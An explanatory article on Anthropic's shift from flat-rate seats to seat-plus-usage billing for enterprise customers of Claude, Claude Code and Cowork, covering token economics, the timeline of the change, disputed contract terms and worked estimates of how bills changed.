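# Anthropic's switch from flat-rate to usage-based billing for enterprise customers

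## How do companies pay for an AI model, and why does each use cost money?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in 2021, that sells access to its Claude family of AI models. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Its large business customers used to pay a flat monthly fee for each employee with access, which covered a certain amount of use. In late 2025 Anthropic began moving them to a smaller fee plus a separate charge for everything they use. Most of the argument about the switch stems from what each use of an AI model costs the company that runs it.

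Claude Code and Cowork add more to companies' bills than Claude's chat window does. Both are agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps. Claude Code is an agent for coding. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of such tools, describes a loop in which the model searches a body of code, edits a file or runs a command, gets the result back, and chooses its next action, until it judges the task complete. Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, is an agent for office work. It reads and writes files on the user's computer and works across programs such as Slack and Google Drive, according to Anthropic's *The Claude Cowork product guide*. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic built Cowork after people had started using Claude Code for work unrelated to code.

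### Tokens and inference

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Tokens* splits "The tokenizer rocks." into five: "The", "token", "izer", "rocks" and the full stop. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* suggests that 100 tokens are about 75 words of ordinary English, but the count depends on the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that its Opus 4.7 model turns the same text into 1 to 1.35 times as many tokens. The same page can therefore cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

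Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, takes time on specialised chips, and customers are in effect paying for that time. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* divides the work into two phases. The chip first processes all the input, then produces the output one token at a time, so a 200-token answer takes 200 successive runs of the model. Each output token therefore takes much more chip time than an input token, and Anthropic charges roughly five times as much for it.

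Ordinary software, such as a text editor, may cost a great deal to write, but each additional customer adds almost nothing to the vendor's costs, and the program probably runs on the customer's own machine. The editor costs everyone the same whether a programmer uses it to fix one bug in an afternoon or fifty. An AI company, by contrast, needs chips that it has bought or rented to serve every request. One more request may cost little beyond electricity when some chips are idle, but when they are all busy, the company has to make someone wait or find more chips.

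### One question, and one small repair

A 75-word chat question is about 100 tokens. The chat application puts standing instructions before it and sends both to the model as one request, and the model writes an answer of perhaps 200 tokens. If the user asks a follow-up, the application has to send the first question and its answer again with the new question, because the model retains nothing between requests. A short conversation still uses few tokens. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, prices a quick question to a lightweight model in its AI assistant at a fraction of a cent.

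Now suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, a test being a short program that checks whether another piece of code works. Anthropic's guide follows such a job through five requests:

1. Claude Code sends its standing instructions, a description of the tools available and the programmer's message. The model responds with a call to read the test file.
2. Claude Code adds that file to the conversation and sends everything again. The model calls for the file under test.
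3. Everything goes out once more with the second file at the end, and the model responds with an edit.
4. Claude Code makes the edit, appends the result and resends the lot. The model calls for the test to be run.
5. The test output goes in, along with all that came before. The test passes, and the model writes a short summary.

The programmer typed one line, but the model also receives standing instructions, which alone come to 4,200 tokens in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a Claude Code session. A typical turn sends tens of thousands of tokens to the model and returns a few hundred.

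Each request repeats the ones before it, so the total number of tokens grows much faster than the number of requests. If each request adds 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the first carries 2,000 and the second 4,000, and *n* requests carry 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. Ten requests use 110,000 tokens, while forty use 1.64 million, about fifteen times as many for four times the requests. Splitting those forty requests into four separate sessions of ten would use 440,000 tokens, which is why Anthropic advises users to start fresh for each new task.

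Caching avoids much of this cost. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server can reuse its work on that part and process only what is new. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read text from the cache and up to twice the normal price to store it there. It warns that a change near the start of the conversation, a switch to another model or a long enough break will cause the whole history to be processed again at the higher rates. The *FlowPlan* paper notes that caching lowers the price of the repeated tokens without reducing their number.

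Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gives a sample session that used 1,200 tokens of fresh input, 5,300 of output, 50,000 written to the cache and 940,000 read from it, for an estimated $0.55. Cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, so the 940,000 tokens cost as much as 94,000 fresh ones. Output costs five times the input price, so the 5,300 output tokens cost as much as 26,500 fresh ones. The cache reads therefore cost more than three times as much as the output. Without the cache, the session would have cost roughly five times as much.

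In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. The models date mostly from 2025, and the chats and the repairs were different tasks. The gap in money is smaller than the gap in tokens because most of the tokens were cheap cached ones, but it is probably still large.

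The study's findings on variation may matter as much for pricing. On the same problem, the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. People also couldn't reliably judge the cost by looking at the job. Nearly 7% of the repairs that experts expected to take under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average repair in the over-an-hour group. Bai and colleagues also had the models estimate their own token use beforehand. The estimates were consistently too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best).

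### Who pays for the heavy user

Somebody has to carry that uncertainty, and the choice of pricing scheme largely settles who.

The first possibility is a flat fee per user, or seat, that includes an allowance of use. For example, suppose a vendor's only customer has 100 employees, each on a $50 monthly seat. Ninety of them ask occasional questions and cost the vendor $20 each a month to serve. The other ten run agents and cost $200 each. The vendor takes in $5,000 a month and spends $3,800, so it makes money overall despite losing $150 on each heavy user. Then twenty of the light users start running agents too, which their seats already cover. The vendor's monthly costs rise to $7,400, while its income stays at $5,000.

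A flat price therefore depends on having enough customers who pay for more than they use. The allowance limits how much the vendor can lose on any one seat, but it doesn't help much if a large share of users get near the limit. The research firm Forrester argues in *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* that Anthropic's former seats made economic sense only while most users consumed a small part of what they had paid for, and that agents and automated scripts ended that. GitHub (2026) similarly acknowledged that a quick question to its coding assistant, Copilot, could cost the user the same as an autonomous session of several hours, and that GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost.

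The balancing can work if use is spread evenly enough. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code costs large companies an average of around $13 per developer for each day of active use, and 90% of users stay below $30. A flat price could probably cover those users. The problem is the remaining 10%, and more people may start to use it as heavily as they do.

Under pure metering, the customer pays for each token and owes nothing in a month without use. AI companies usually sell access this way through an API, the interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Metering shifts the cost of heavy use to the customer, who also pays for runs that fail and may struggle to budget because use is hard to predict. The vendor no longer loses money on its heaviest users, as long as the price per token exceeds the cost of providing it. But the vendor takes on a different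 risk, because it has to arrange for chips in advance and its income can fall whenever customers cut back.

A seat fee plus metering falls between these, and its exact position depends on how much use the seat includes. Since June 2026, a Copilot business seat at $19 a month has included $19 of credits. A company can pool the credits among its staff and decide whether to pay for more when they run out. Light users still offset heavy ones, but within the customer's own organisation, so the customer benefits. Under Anthropic's newer enterprise terms, the seat fee includes no use. It gives Anthropic a small, steady income, and the customer bears nearly all the risk of heavy use.

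Some contracts add a committed spend, an amount the customer agrees in advance to pay even if it uses less. The customer then also bears part of the risk of *light* use. Forrester therefore tells buyers to worry less about the price per seat than about the usage forecast behind the commitment.

### Margin and run rate

A change in billing scheme can affect a vendor's gross margin, which is revenue minus cost of revenue, as a share of revenue. Cost of revenue is what the vendor's accounts assign to serving customers. In the first month, the invented company had $5,000 in revenue and a cost of revenue of $3,800, which left $1,200, a gross margin of 24%. After the twenty extra employees started using agents, the margin fell to minus 48%. Cost of revenue doesn't include training the next model, so a company can have a healthy gross margin and still lose money overall.

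Suppose the vendor now cuts the seat price to $10 and charges $12,000 for the metered use. Revenue is $13,000 and the cost is still $7,400, which gives a gross margin of 43%. These figures assume that nobody cuts back, but people who see a price for each task may well do fewer tasks.

Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. Anthropic reportedly calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and adding monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column by Karen Kwok quoted in Willison (2026). For the invented vendor, if the $12,000 in metered sales came in over 28 days, those sales would contribute $156,000 and subscriptions $12,000, for a total of $168,000. If the customer halved its use the next month, the total would fall to $90,000. Under the old flat fee, it would have been $60,000 in both months.

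A run rate can also differ widely from revenue measured over a slightly longer period. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* (2026) reports a run rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July, which Reuters got from an unnamed source, and preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion. Four quarters at that level would total about $46 billion. Both figures can be right if revenue was much higher in July than in the months before it.

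## What exactly did Anthropic change, and when?

Anthropic removed the usage allowance from its Enterprise seats, lowered the seat fee and began charging for every token at its published API rates. It introduced these terms in November 2025 and revised them in February 2026. The press reported them on 14 April 2026. Companies on the old terms keep them until their contracts come up for renewal, so the change may have reached a given customer months before or after the reports.

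### The old seats

The flat-rate plan took its final form on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic added its coding agent, Claude Code, to its business subscriptions. Administrators could choose between two seats for each employee, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans*. A Standard seat covered the Claude application, and a Premium seat added Claude Code and a larger allowance. Anthropic began to withdraw the flat fee about three months later.

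Anthropic doesn't publish what Enterprise customers paid for these seats, and its help pages refer them to their account managers, so the figures here come from firms that help companies buy software. NPI Financial's *Anthropic’s New Pricing Model* (2025) gives $200 per user per month for Premium and $40 for Standard. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers* reports that Fredrik Filipsson, co-founder of the licensing adviser Redress Compliance, told the technology news site The Information that customers had been paying up to $200. The top price is fairly reliable because the two advisers agree on it, but only NPI gives the $40 figure.

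The fee always covered a limited amount of use, which Anthropic loosely described as enough for a typical workday and enforced through limits that reset. *Extra Usage for Claude for Work (Team and Enterprise) Plans* lists weekly Claude Code caps for Premium seats on the Team plan, Anthropic's subscription for smaller organisations. The caps are 50 to 95 hours with the mid-range Sonnet 4 model and 3 to 7 hours with the more expensive Opus 4. Enterprise Premium seats also had a weekly cap, but customers had to ask Anthropic for the numbers.

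When employees reached their usage limit, they could keep working if their company had turned on "extra usage", and Anthropic charged for the additional tokens at API rates. At the time, Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for requests of up to 200,000 tokens, and Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75. Anthropic invoiced Enterprise customers for extra usage at the end of each month. A company could cap this spending for the whole organisation, for everyone with a given type of seat, or for one person. If it left extra usage off, employees had to wait for their limit to reset, and the company paid only the seat fees.

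The old plan already included usage-based charges, but they applied only after an employee had used up the allowance, and the customer could keep them switched off. The new plan charges for usage from the first token, with no way to switch this off.

### November 2025 to February 2026

The November date comes from an Anthropic spokesperson, who gave it to the technology site Gizmodo after the site had presented the pricing as new (*Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users Amid Complaints Its Model Is Getting Worse*). A company accused of a sudden price rise has some interest in showing that the rise is old. But NPI described the new model in a post dated 12 December 2025, four months before the press did, which is good independent evidence for the claim.

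According to NPI, Anthropic was replacing Premium and Standard seats with a $20 "Claude Code" seat for technical staff and a $10 "Claude.ai" seat for everyone else, and charging for usage on top. Some customers were still getting the old prices at renewal, while others had to take the new model. Outsiders can easily miss a contract-by-contract rollout like this, since a company would normally learn of it from a quote.

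By January 2026, the change had reached Anthropic's public help page for Enterprise, which described a base seat fee plus the cost of actual use, according to archived copies Gizmodo checked in the Wayback Machine. The page listed two seat types, Chat and Chat + Claude Code. The names differ from NPI's, but the division between technical and other staff is the same.

On 12 February, Anthropic began letting organisations buy Enterprise on its website without talking to a salesperson. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve* (2026) calls the pricing a "seat-plus-usage model" and states that use is billed at API rates. The spokesperson told Gizmodo that Anthropic also merged the two seats into one that month, which costs $20 per user per month and covers chat, Claude Code and Cowork. The price was still $20 per seat plus usage on 22 August 2026, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude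 · Anthropic*, a tracker's copy of the pricing page.

The merger simplified the price list, but if NPI's $10 figure is right, a company with 1,000 employees who only chat would pay $10,000 more a month in seat fees than it would have with the cheaper of the two old seats. Those employees would also have seats that cover agents. Under the two-seat arrangement, a company could keep most of its staff from using Claude Code, and avoid paying for the tokens, by buying them the cheaper seat.

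| | Standard and Premium | Chat and Chat + Claude Code | Single Enterprise seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered to new customers | Until the switch that began in November 2025 | From about November 2025 | From February 2026 |
| Seat fee per user per month | $40 and $200, as reported | $10 and $20, as reported | $20 |
| Use included | An allowance, with limits | None | None |
| Charge for other use | API rates, if the company turned it on | API rates | API rates |
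| Claude Code | With Premium, from August 2025 | With the dearer seat | With every seat |

The last column doesn't apply to organisations that need a setup compliant with HIPAA, the American law on health information. They still get separate Chat and Chat + Claude Code seats and can't have the single seat, according to Anthropic's *Purchase and manage seats on Enterprise plans*.

### What existing customers were told

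It is harder to date Anthropic's policy for customers who already had flat-rate seats than its policy for new ones. According to Gizmodo's reading of the archived page, in February all new Enterprise customers would have usage-based billing, while those on legacy plans would retain the seat-based model. By mid-April, the page stated that legacy plans would move to the single seat at their next renewal. Anthropic may have tightened its policy between those dates, or it may have always meant that legacy customers would keep their seats only until renewal. NPI's report that some customers faced the new terms at renewal in December supports the second explanation.

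According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, customers with either older kind of seat will move to the single Enterprise seat at their next contract renewal, and those with Standard and Premium seats can ask to move sooner. Until they move, they keep their current seat types and limits. Assuming a one-year contract, a company that renewed on the old terms in October 2025 would have kept its allowance until October 2026. A company whose contract ended in March 2026 would have switched to the new billing shortly before the press reported the change.

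### The news in April

The Information's report of 14 April 2026 ran under a headline about Anthropic changing its pricing as demand jumped. It opened by saying that businesses with heavy users would probably pay significantly more, and that some customers had started to notice the change in recent weeks. The change could still have been made in November, because customers would notice it when their own contracts ran out.

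Other outlets left out this qualification when they retold the story. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, wrote that the changes had taken effect in recent weeks, and repeated Filipsson's estimate that heavy users' costs would double or triple. Gizmodo's first version also suggested that the pricing model was new as of April. On 17 April the site added a correction saying that Anthropic had introduced usage-based pricing late the previous year, and that many customers were only noticing as their legacy plans expired.

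A day after the correction, *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported the terms from NPI's December post, including the $10 and $20 seats, as current. Anthropic had by then been selling the single $20 seat for about two months. Forrester later gave the same outdated prices and dated the announcement to May 2026. These articles all describe one change, but a reader comparing them could conclude that Anthropic had changed its enterprise pricing in December, April and May.

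### How the new billing works

The seat fee is now the small, fixed part of the bill, and Anthropic charges it annually in advance. Its help page gives the example of a company that starts on 1 January with 50 seats and adds ten on 1 April. At $20 per seat per month, the company would pay $12,000 at the start and another $1,800 in April for the remaining nine months. A company that bought online can't give seats back before the year ends. Removing an employee frees the seat for a colleague but doesn't reduce the seat fee.

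The rest of the bill depends on how many tokens the whole organisation uses across chat, Claude Code and Cowork, which Anthropic charges at its standard API rates. A company that requires its requests to run in the United States pays 10% more for recent models. A company therefore pays $20 a month for an employee who never opens Claude, and $20 plus the token charges for one who runs agents all day.

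How a company pays depends on how it bought the plan. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, an organisation can buy it online ("self-serve") with a minimum of 20 seats, or through the sales team with a minimum of 50.

Self-serve customers pay for use in advance by buying credits that everyone in the organisation shares. When the balance reaches zero, Claude stops working for all of them until someone with billing rights buys more. Customers who pay by card can set up automatic top-ups, but this isn't available to those who pay by bank transfer. Anthropic adds their credits only once the payment has settled, so they need to buy more well before they run out.

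Customers who bought through the sales team have no prepaid balance. Anthropic measures their use over the month and invoices them afterwards ("in arrears"). One employee's heavy use can't cut off colleagues by emptying a shared balance, but it does increase the bill. Companies that buy self-serve through Amazon's online marketplace also pay in arrears, and Amazon collects the money.

Self-serve customers can therefore never owe more for usage than they have chosen to pay, but their access may stop suddenly. Customers who pay in arrears risk a larger bill than they planned for unless they set a limit. Both groups can set monthly spend limits for the whole organisation and for individual users, and whichever limit an employee reaches first applies. For example, if a company sets limits of $10,000 for the organisation and $500 per person, twenty employees who each spend $500 will exhaust the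 organisation's limit, and a twenty-first will be blocked even if they haven't used Claude that month. Access resumes when an administrator raises the limit or, for customers who pay in arrears, when the next billing period begins. Administrators can also set the limits to "unlimited", in which case Anthropic bills for all usage.

These controls resemble the ones for extra usage in August 2025, but they now cap all of a company's use, not just use beyond an allowance. Under the earlier controls, a company could set its extra usage cap to zero and its staff could still work every day within the allowance.

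The spokesperson told Gizmodo that pooled use means "heavy users don't hit walls". That is true of Anthropic's own limits, since usage-based plans have none per seat, but employers can still block heavy users by setting spend limits. Anthropic shows administrators how many employees a spend limit is currently blocking and how many working days are lost to such limits each month. Unlike a Copilot seat, an Anthropic Enterprise seat includes no usage to pool, so employees share either credits the company has bought separately or a single invoice.

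### Who was exempt

An Anthropic spokesperson told The Information that the changes didn't apply to businesses paying for fewer than 150 users, according to PYMNTS. This almost certainly refers to the Team plan, which Anthropic limits to 150 seats. Team customers still pay a flat rate. A Standard seat costs $20 a month with annual billing or $25 without, and a Premium seat costs $100 or $125. Both include a usage allowance, and when it runs out, the customer can buy "usage credits" to keep people working. These are separate from the credits that self-serve Enterprise customers buy for all their use. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* notes that usage credits don't apply to usage-based plans, which have no allowance.

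The exemption depends on the plan, not the company's size. A firm with 30 employees that buys Enterprise, perhaps because it needs audit logs or control over how long Anthropic keeps its data, pays for every token. On annual billing, $20 a month buys either a Team seat with Claude Code and some use included, or an Enterprise seat with Claude Code and no use included. Instead of included use, the Enterprise customer gets administration and security features and freedom from Anthropic's usage limits. A company that needs more than 150 seats can't choose the Team plan.

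### The disputed terms

In its December post, NPI also claimed that Anthropic required customers to commit to a monthly amount of spending and that it abolished discounts of 10 to 15% on API prices. Much of the later coverage repeated these claims. NPI sells help with negotiating such terms, so it gains if buyers find them alarming. But it also sees quotes that Anthropic doesn't publish, so its post is useful evidence of what the sales team was asking for in late 2025.

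Anthropic's pages largely support NPI's account of the seats. They confirm that Anthropic had a usage-based plan with two seat types at different prices, and that it has closed the plan to new customers apart from the health-data exception. They don't give the prices. The $10 and $20 figures are probably accurate for the winter of 2025–26, but wrong for what Anthropic was offering most new customers by April.

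Anthropic's help page does not describe the mandatory commitment that NPI and Tarre reported. NPI wrote that Anthropic estimates a customer's monthly use and expects it to commit to that sum, which it then pays whether it uses less or more. Taken literally, this would make any use above the estimate free. In Tarre's more plausible version, the customer owes the sum even if it uses less, so the commitment works as a minimum. According to the help page, self-serve customers buy credits as they need them, and sales-assisted customers pay for what they actually use in each billing period.

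Commitments do exist, however. In its February announcement, Anthropic invited organisations that wanted "tiered incentives on usage commitments" to contact its sales team. The phrase suggests that commitments are optional and earn better terms as they grow, whereas NPI had described them as mandatory, with no reward for committing more. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, from September 2026, also reports that Anthropic gives discounts to enterprise customers. *AI*, a newsletter post about that report (Parekh, 2026), describes large buyers committing to millions of dollars a year in exchange for these discounts. Anthropic may have demanded commitments from everyone in late 2025 and softened its terms by February, or NPI may have generalised from the quotes its own clients received. The public pages can't show which happened, because sales-assisted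 customers negotiate their own contracts.

The lost discount is similar. Anthropic's pages now refer to "standard API rates", which fits NPI's claim that customers no longer get a discount automatically. But in August 2025 Anthropic's help page already priced extra usage at API rates, without mentioning a discount. If customers were getting 10 to 15% off, the discount must have been in their individual contracts, and no Anthropic page confirms that it existed or that it ended. For a customer that did have one, losing it would itself raise the cost of the same tokens by about 11 to 18%, even though Anthropic's list prices hadn't changed. A large buyer might since have won some of that back by committing to spend more, but a company that buys online at the published rates can't do that.

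## Did bills really triple?

The cost probably did triple for some heavy users of Claude Code. A whole company's bill was much less likely to triple, and some companies probably paid less. These conclusions rest on arithmetic and Anthropic's averages, because no customer appears to have published its bills from before and after the switch.

The claim comes from Fredrik Filipsson of Redress Compliance, a former Oracle employee. His forecast that costs would double or triple covered only heavy users. PYMNTS reports that the IT executives who spoke to The Information were still watching to see whether their bills would go up substantially.

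None of the press accounts includes a calculation behind the estimate. Filipsson's firm works only for buyers, so he has probably seen more of these contracts than most people, but he also benefits when buyers are worried. His firm describes the results of its own Claude Enterprise cost-modelling tool as "directional", and it is sensible to read his estimate the same way.

It isn't clear whether "heavy users" meant people or companies. The Information wrote about businesses whose employees use Claude heavily, while Gizmodo wrote that costs could triple for some enterprise customers. The difference matters because one employee's cost can triple while the employer's total bill hardly changes.

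### The break-even for one seat

For an employee who stayed within the allowance of a $200 Premium seat, the comparison is simple:

| Metered use per month | Per day, over 20 working days | New bill | Compared with a $200 seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $120 | 40% lower |
| $180 | $9 | $200 | The same |
| $380 | $19 | $400 | Double |
| $580 | $29 | $600 | Triple |

The thresholds are much lower for the old $40 Standard seat. The new bill exceeds the old one once metered use passes $20 a month, and is three times as high at $100. An office worker's cost could therefore triple on modest use, although the increase would be only $80 a month.

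Redress Compliance makes the same point in general terms in its guide to Claude's enterprise pricing, saying that seats are cheaper for heavy daily users and metered rates are cheaper for occasional ones. The remaining question is how many people use more than $180 or $580 worth of tokens a month.

### How much developers use

Anthropic says Claude Code costs large companies an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month. The seat fee brings the total to $170 to $270, which is between 15% less and 35% more than the old Premium seat cost.

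Bills could have tripled for the heaviest users. A developer who uses $30 a day, the level that 90% of users stay below, for 20 days a month costs $620 including the seat fee, or 3.1 times the old price. So up to about one developer in ten could have passed the tripling point, provided that they used Claude Code every working day. Many don't, since the monthly figures imply 12 to 19 active days at the average of $13 per active day. However, the figures leave out chat and Cowork, which Anthropic also charges for.

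VibeCodeHQ's *Claude Enterprise Has Been Usage-Based for Six Months. Today Everyone Noticed* (2026), a blog post written as the news spread, guesses that an engineer who runs Claude Code all day on an Opus model could easily use $400 to $600 a month. Adding the seat fee gives 2.1 to 3.1 times the old price, which is almost exactly Filipsson's range, so he may have reasoned similarly.

Checking his claim a few weeks earlier would have produced a different answer. In July 2025, the same Anthropic page listed an average of $6 per developer per day, with 90% of users below $12, and about $50 to $60 per month with the Sonnet 4 model. A developer who used $12 a day for 20 days would cost $260 under the new billing, 30% more than the old seat. The average developer, at $50 to $60 a month, would cost less than half as much as before.

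Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Doubled Its Claude Code Cost Estimate* dates the change from $6 to $13 to 15 April 2026, the day after The Information's report, and notes that Anthropic didn't announce it. A marketing agency's blog is weak evidence for an exact date. But VibeCodeHQ's post already quotes the $13 figure, along with the older figures of $6 a day and most users under $12, which it wrongly credits to third parties, so Anthropic probably changed the page within a day or so of the report. The lower figures had been up since at least July 2025 and were likely out of date by April, so the higher ones are a better guide to what developers were using that month.

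Later figures in the S-1 suggest that the top of the range went even higher. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, according to Amplifying's product profile, *Claude Code*. That is up to about $1,500 a month each, the price of seven and a half old Premium seats. Amplifying rightly warns that the S-1 compares an extreme group with an average, so the figures don't show what a typical Claude Code user spends.

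The $75 figure is more surprising, because if ordinary office users cost close to that, they cost almost twice as much as an old Standard seat. But a few heavy Cowork users may be raising the average a lot, and Cowork didn't exist when Anthropic was selling Standard seats to new customers.

### What a coding session cost in April 2026

At the time of the report, Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* confirms these prices and says the per-token rate is the same for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. Storing text in the cache for five minutes cost 1.25 times the input price, according to Anthropic's API documentation.

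These prices can be applied to the sample Claude Code session that Anthropic's cost page reports at $0.55:

| | Tokens | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1,200 | $0.004 | $0.006 |
| Output | 5,300 | $0.080 | $0.133 |
| Written to the cache | 50,000 | $0.188 | $0.313 |
| Read from the cache | 940,000 | $0.282 | $0.470 |
| **Total with caching** | | **$0.55** | **$0.92** |
| **Total without caching** | | **$3.05** | **$5.09** |

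With caching, a developer using Opus 4.6 could run about 195 such sessions a month, or nearly ten every working day, before costing more than the old Premium seat. Without caching, the number would be 35, but that is a worst case because Claude Code normally uses the cache.

The sample session is small. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Claude Code on 358 coding tasks and priced them at API rates, and Amplifying lists the results. At medium effort, the average task cost $1.27 with Opus 4.6 and $1.02 with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was therefore about 20% cheaper per task, although its price per token is 40% lower.

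The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, made a much bigger difference. With Opus 4.7, a task cost $1.24 at medium effort and $4.14 at the maximum. A developer would need to run about 23 tasks every working day at medium effort to reach three times the old seat price, but only seven at maximum effort. If two people did the same job at different effort settings, one's bill could therefore be above Filipsson's estimate and the other's below it.

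Opus 4.7 complicates the picture in another way. Anthropic's price sheet lists it at the same $5 and $25 as Opus 4.6, even though it turns the same text into more tokens, a change that Enterprise DNA (2026) complained Anthropic had put in a footnote to the launch announcement. At the maximum increase of 35%, a developer whose use came to $430 a month could have gone up to $580 without doing any more work. In Artificial Analysis's tests, however, Opus 4.7 at medium effort got through tasks with fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 did, and cost slightly less per task. (Anthropic's prices have since come down: Anthropic charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5.)

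### Heavy users who already paid extra

At companies that had turned on extra usage, some heavy users already cost well over $200 under the old billing. The comparison so far is based on $200 for every old seat, regardless of use.

Suppose the allowance was worth $600 a month at API rates, a figure invented for this example because Anthropic didn't state its value in dollars. A developer who used $600 worth cost $200 before the switch and $620 after it, about three times as much. One who used $1,200 worth cost $800 before, because their employer paid for the $600 beyond the allowance, and $1,220 after, about one and a half times as much. For one who used $3,000 worth, the cost rose 16%, from $2,600 to $3,020.

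All three cost $420 more. In general, if the allowance was worth *A* dollars and the employee used *m* dollars' worth, with *m* larger than *A*, the old cost was 200 + *m* − *A* and the new cost is 20 + *m*. The difference is *A* − 180, whatever the value of *m*, because the company loses an allowance worth *A* and saves $180 in seat fees.

People who used up their allowance and then stopped therefore see the largest percentage rise, while the heaviest users see a smaller one. A Premium user's cost could triple for the same amount of work only if the allowance was worth at least $580.

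It may well have been worth that much. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison estimated that 30 days of his own Claude Code use would have cost $1,199.79 at API prices. He paid $100 a month for an individual subscription. Enterprise Premium seats had their own limits, so his estimate doesn't show what they were worth. But if a $200 seat covered as much use, a developer who used all of it would cost $1,220 under the new billing, about six times the old price.

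Customers who had a discount on API rates would see a larger rise. With a 15% discount, the $1,200 user in the example would have cost $710 before the switch, so the new bill would be about 70% higher instead of about 50%.

Old and new bills are harder to compare for companies that had left extra usage turned off, because part of any increase pays for work that the old seat wouldn't have allowed. An Anthropic spokesperson made this argument to The Information, according to a summary by the news site DigitalToday, saying that limits had interrupted some customers' work while others couldn't use all the capacity they had bought. This is a fair point about the new plan's value, but customers who were happy with the limits still pay more.

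### A company with 200 users

A hypothetical company has 80 developers on $200 Premium seats and 120 other staff on $40 Standard seats. This example assumes that everyone uses Claude as much after the switch as before, that the old allowances covered all their usage, and that the company pays list prices.

Ten of the developers are heavy users who each use $600 worth a month, based on Anthropic's figure of $30 a day multiplied by 20 days. The other 70 each use $200 worth, the middle of Anthropic's monthly range. The figure for the remaining staff, $15 each, is a guess.

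| | Old monthly bill | New monthly bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heavy developers | $2,000 | $6,200 | 3.1 times |
| 70 moderate developers | $14,000 | $15,400 | Up 10% |
| 120 light users | $4,800 | $4,200 | Down 12.5% |
| **Whole company** | **$20,800** | **$25,800** | **Up 24%** |

The heavy developers' costs triple, as Filipsson predicted, but the company's total bill rises by about a quarter. Ten people, 5% of the staff, account for most of the increase. Forrester warns its clients about this pattern, in which a few power users drive a disproportionate share of the cost.

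The new total is about $1,550 per employee per year. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that many technically advanced Fortune 500 companies spend well under $2,000 per employee per year on AI, so the example is at least plausible for a large company that has adopted these tools.

If nobody else's usage changed, the ten heavy developers would each have to use about $4,260 worth of tokens a month for this company's whole bill to triple. A company where everyone is a developer on a Premium seat would have to average $580 per person, more than twice the top of Anthropic's range. A few software firms may use that much, but that can't have been common in April 2026 if Anthropic's averages are right.

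The total can also fall if the 200 employees use less than $84 each a month on average. In the example, they average $109. But if the same company had bought Premium seats for everybody, perhaps so that anyone could try Claude Code, it would have been paying $40,000 a month, and the switch would cut its bill by over a third.

The S-1 implies a ceiling of $75 a month for each light user, including the seat fee. If all 120 light users cost that much, the company's total would be $30,600, 47% more than before, and they would add as much to the bill as the ten heavy developers do.

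Contract terms could raise or lower these figures. Suppose the company had a mandatory commitment of the kind Tarre reported, set at the example's $21,800 of use a month, and its staff used only half of that. It would still pay $25,800 a month, whereas without the commitment it would pay $14,900, well below its old bill.

A negotiated discount would lower the new total, but The Information reported in September 2026 that Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought. A company that underestimates its use may therefore have trouble getting the same discount on any extra tokens.

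### Rising use and rising prices

Even a real pair of bills wouldn't isolate the effect of the new terms, because developers were using far more tokens by the time many of the old contracts ran out. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, found that the cost per user rose across the board in the first half of 2026, and that by March some users were spending more on tokens in a month than a junior developer earns. Its data cover rival coding tools as well as Claude Code, so Anthropic's billing can't be the only cause.

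At the levels of use Anthropic reported in July 2025, the example company's heavy developers would each use about $240 worth a month and its moderate ones about $55. The new billing would then cost the company $12,050 a month, 42% less than its flat-rate seats. At the levels Anthropic reported in April 2026, the same switch would raise the bill by 24%.

Tripling a single developer's bill may take both heavier use and the switch to usage-based billing. A developer who used $120 worth of tokens a month in 2025 would have cost $140 under usage-based billing, less than the $200 flat-rate seat. If their use then grew to $580 a month, they would still have cost $200 on the old seat, provided the allowance covered that much use, but $600 under the new terms.

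## Why did computing costs put pressure on flat-rate plans?

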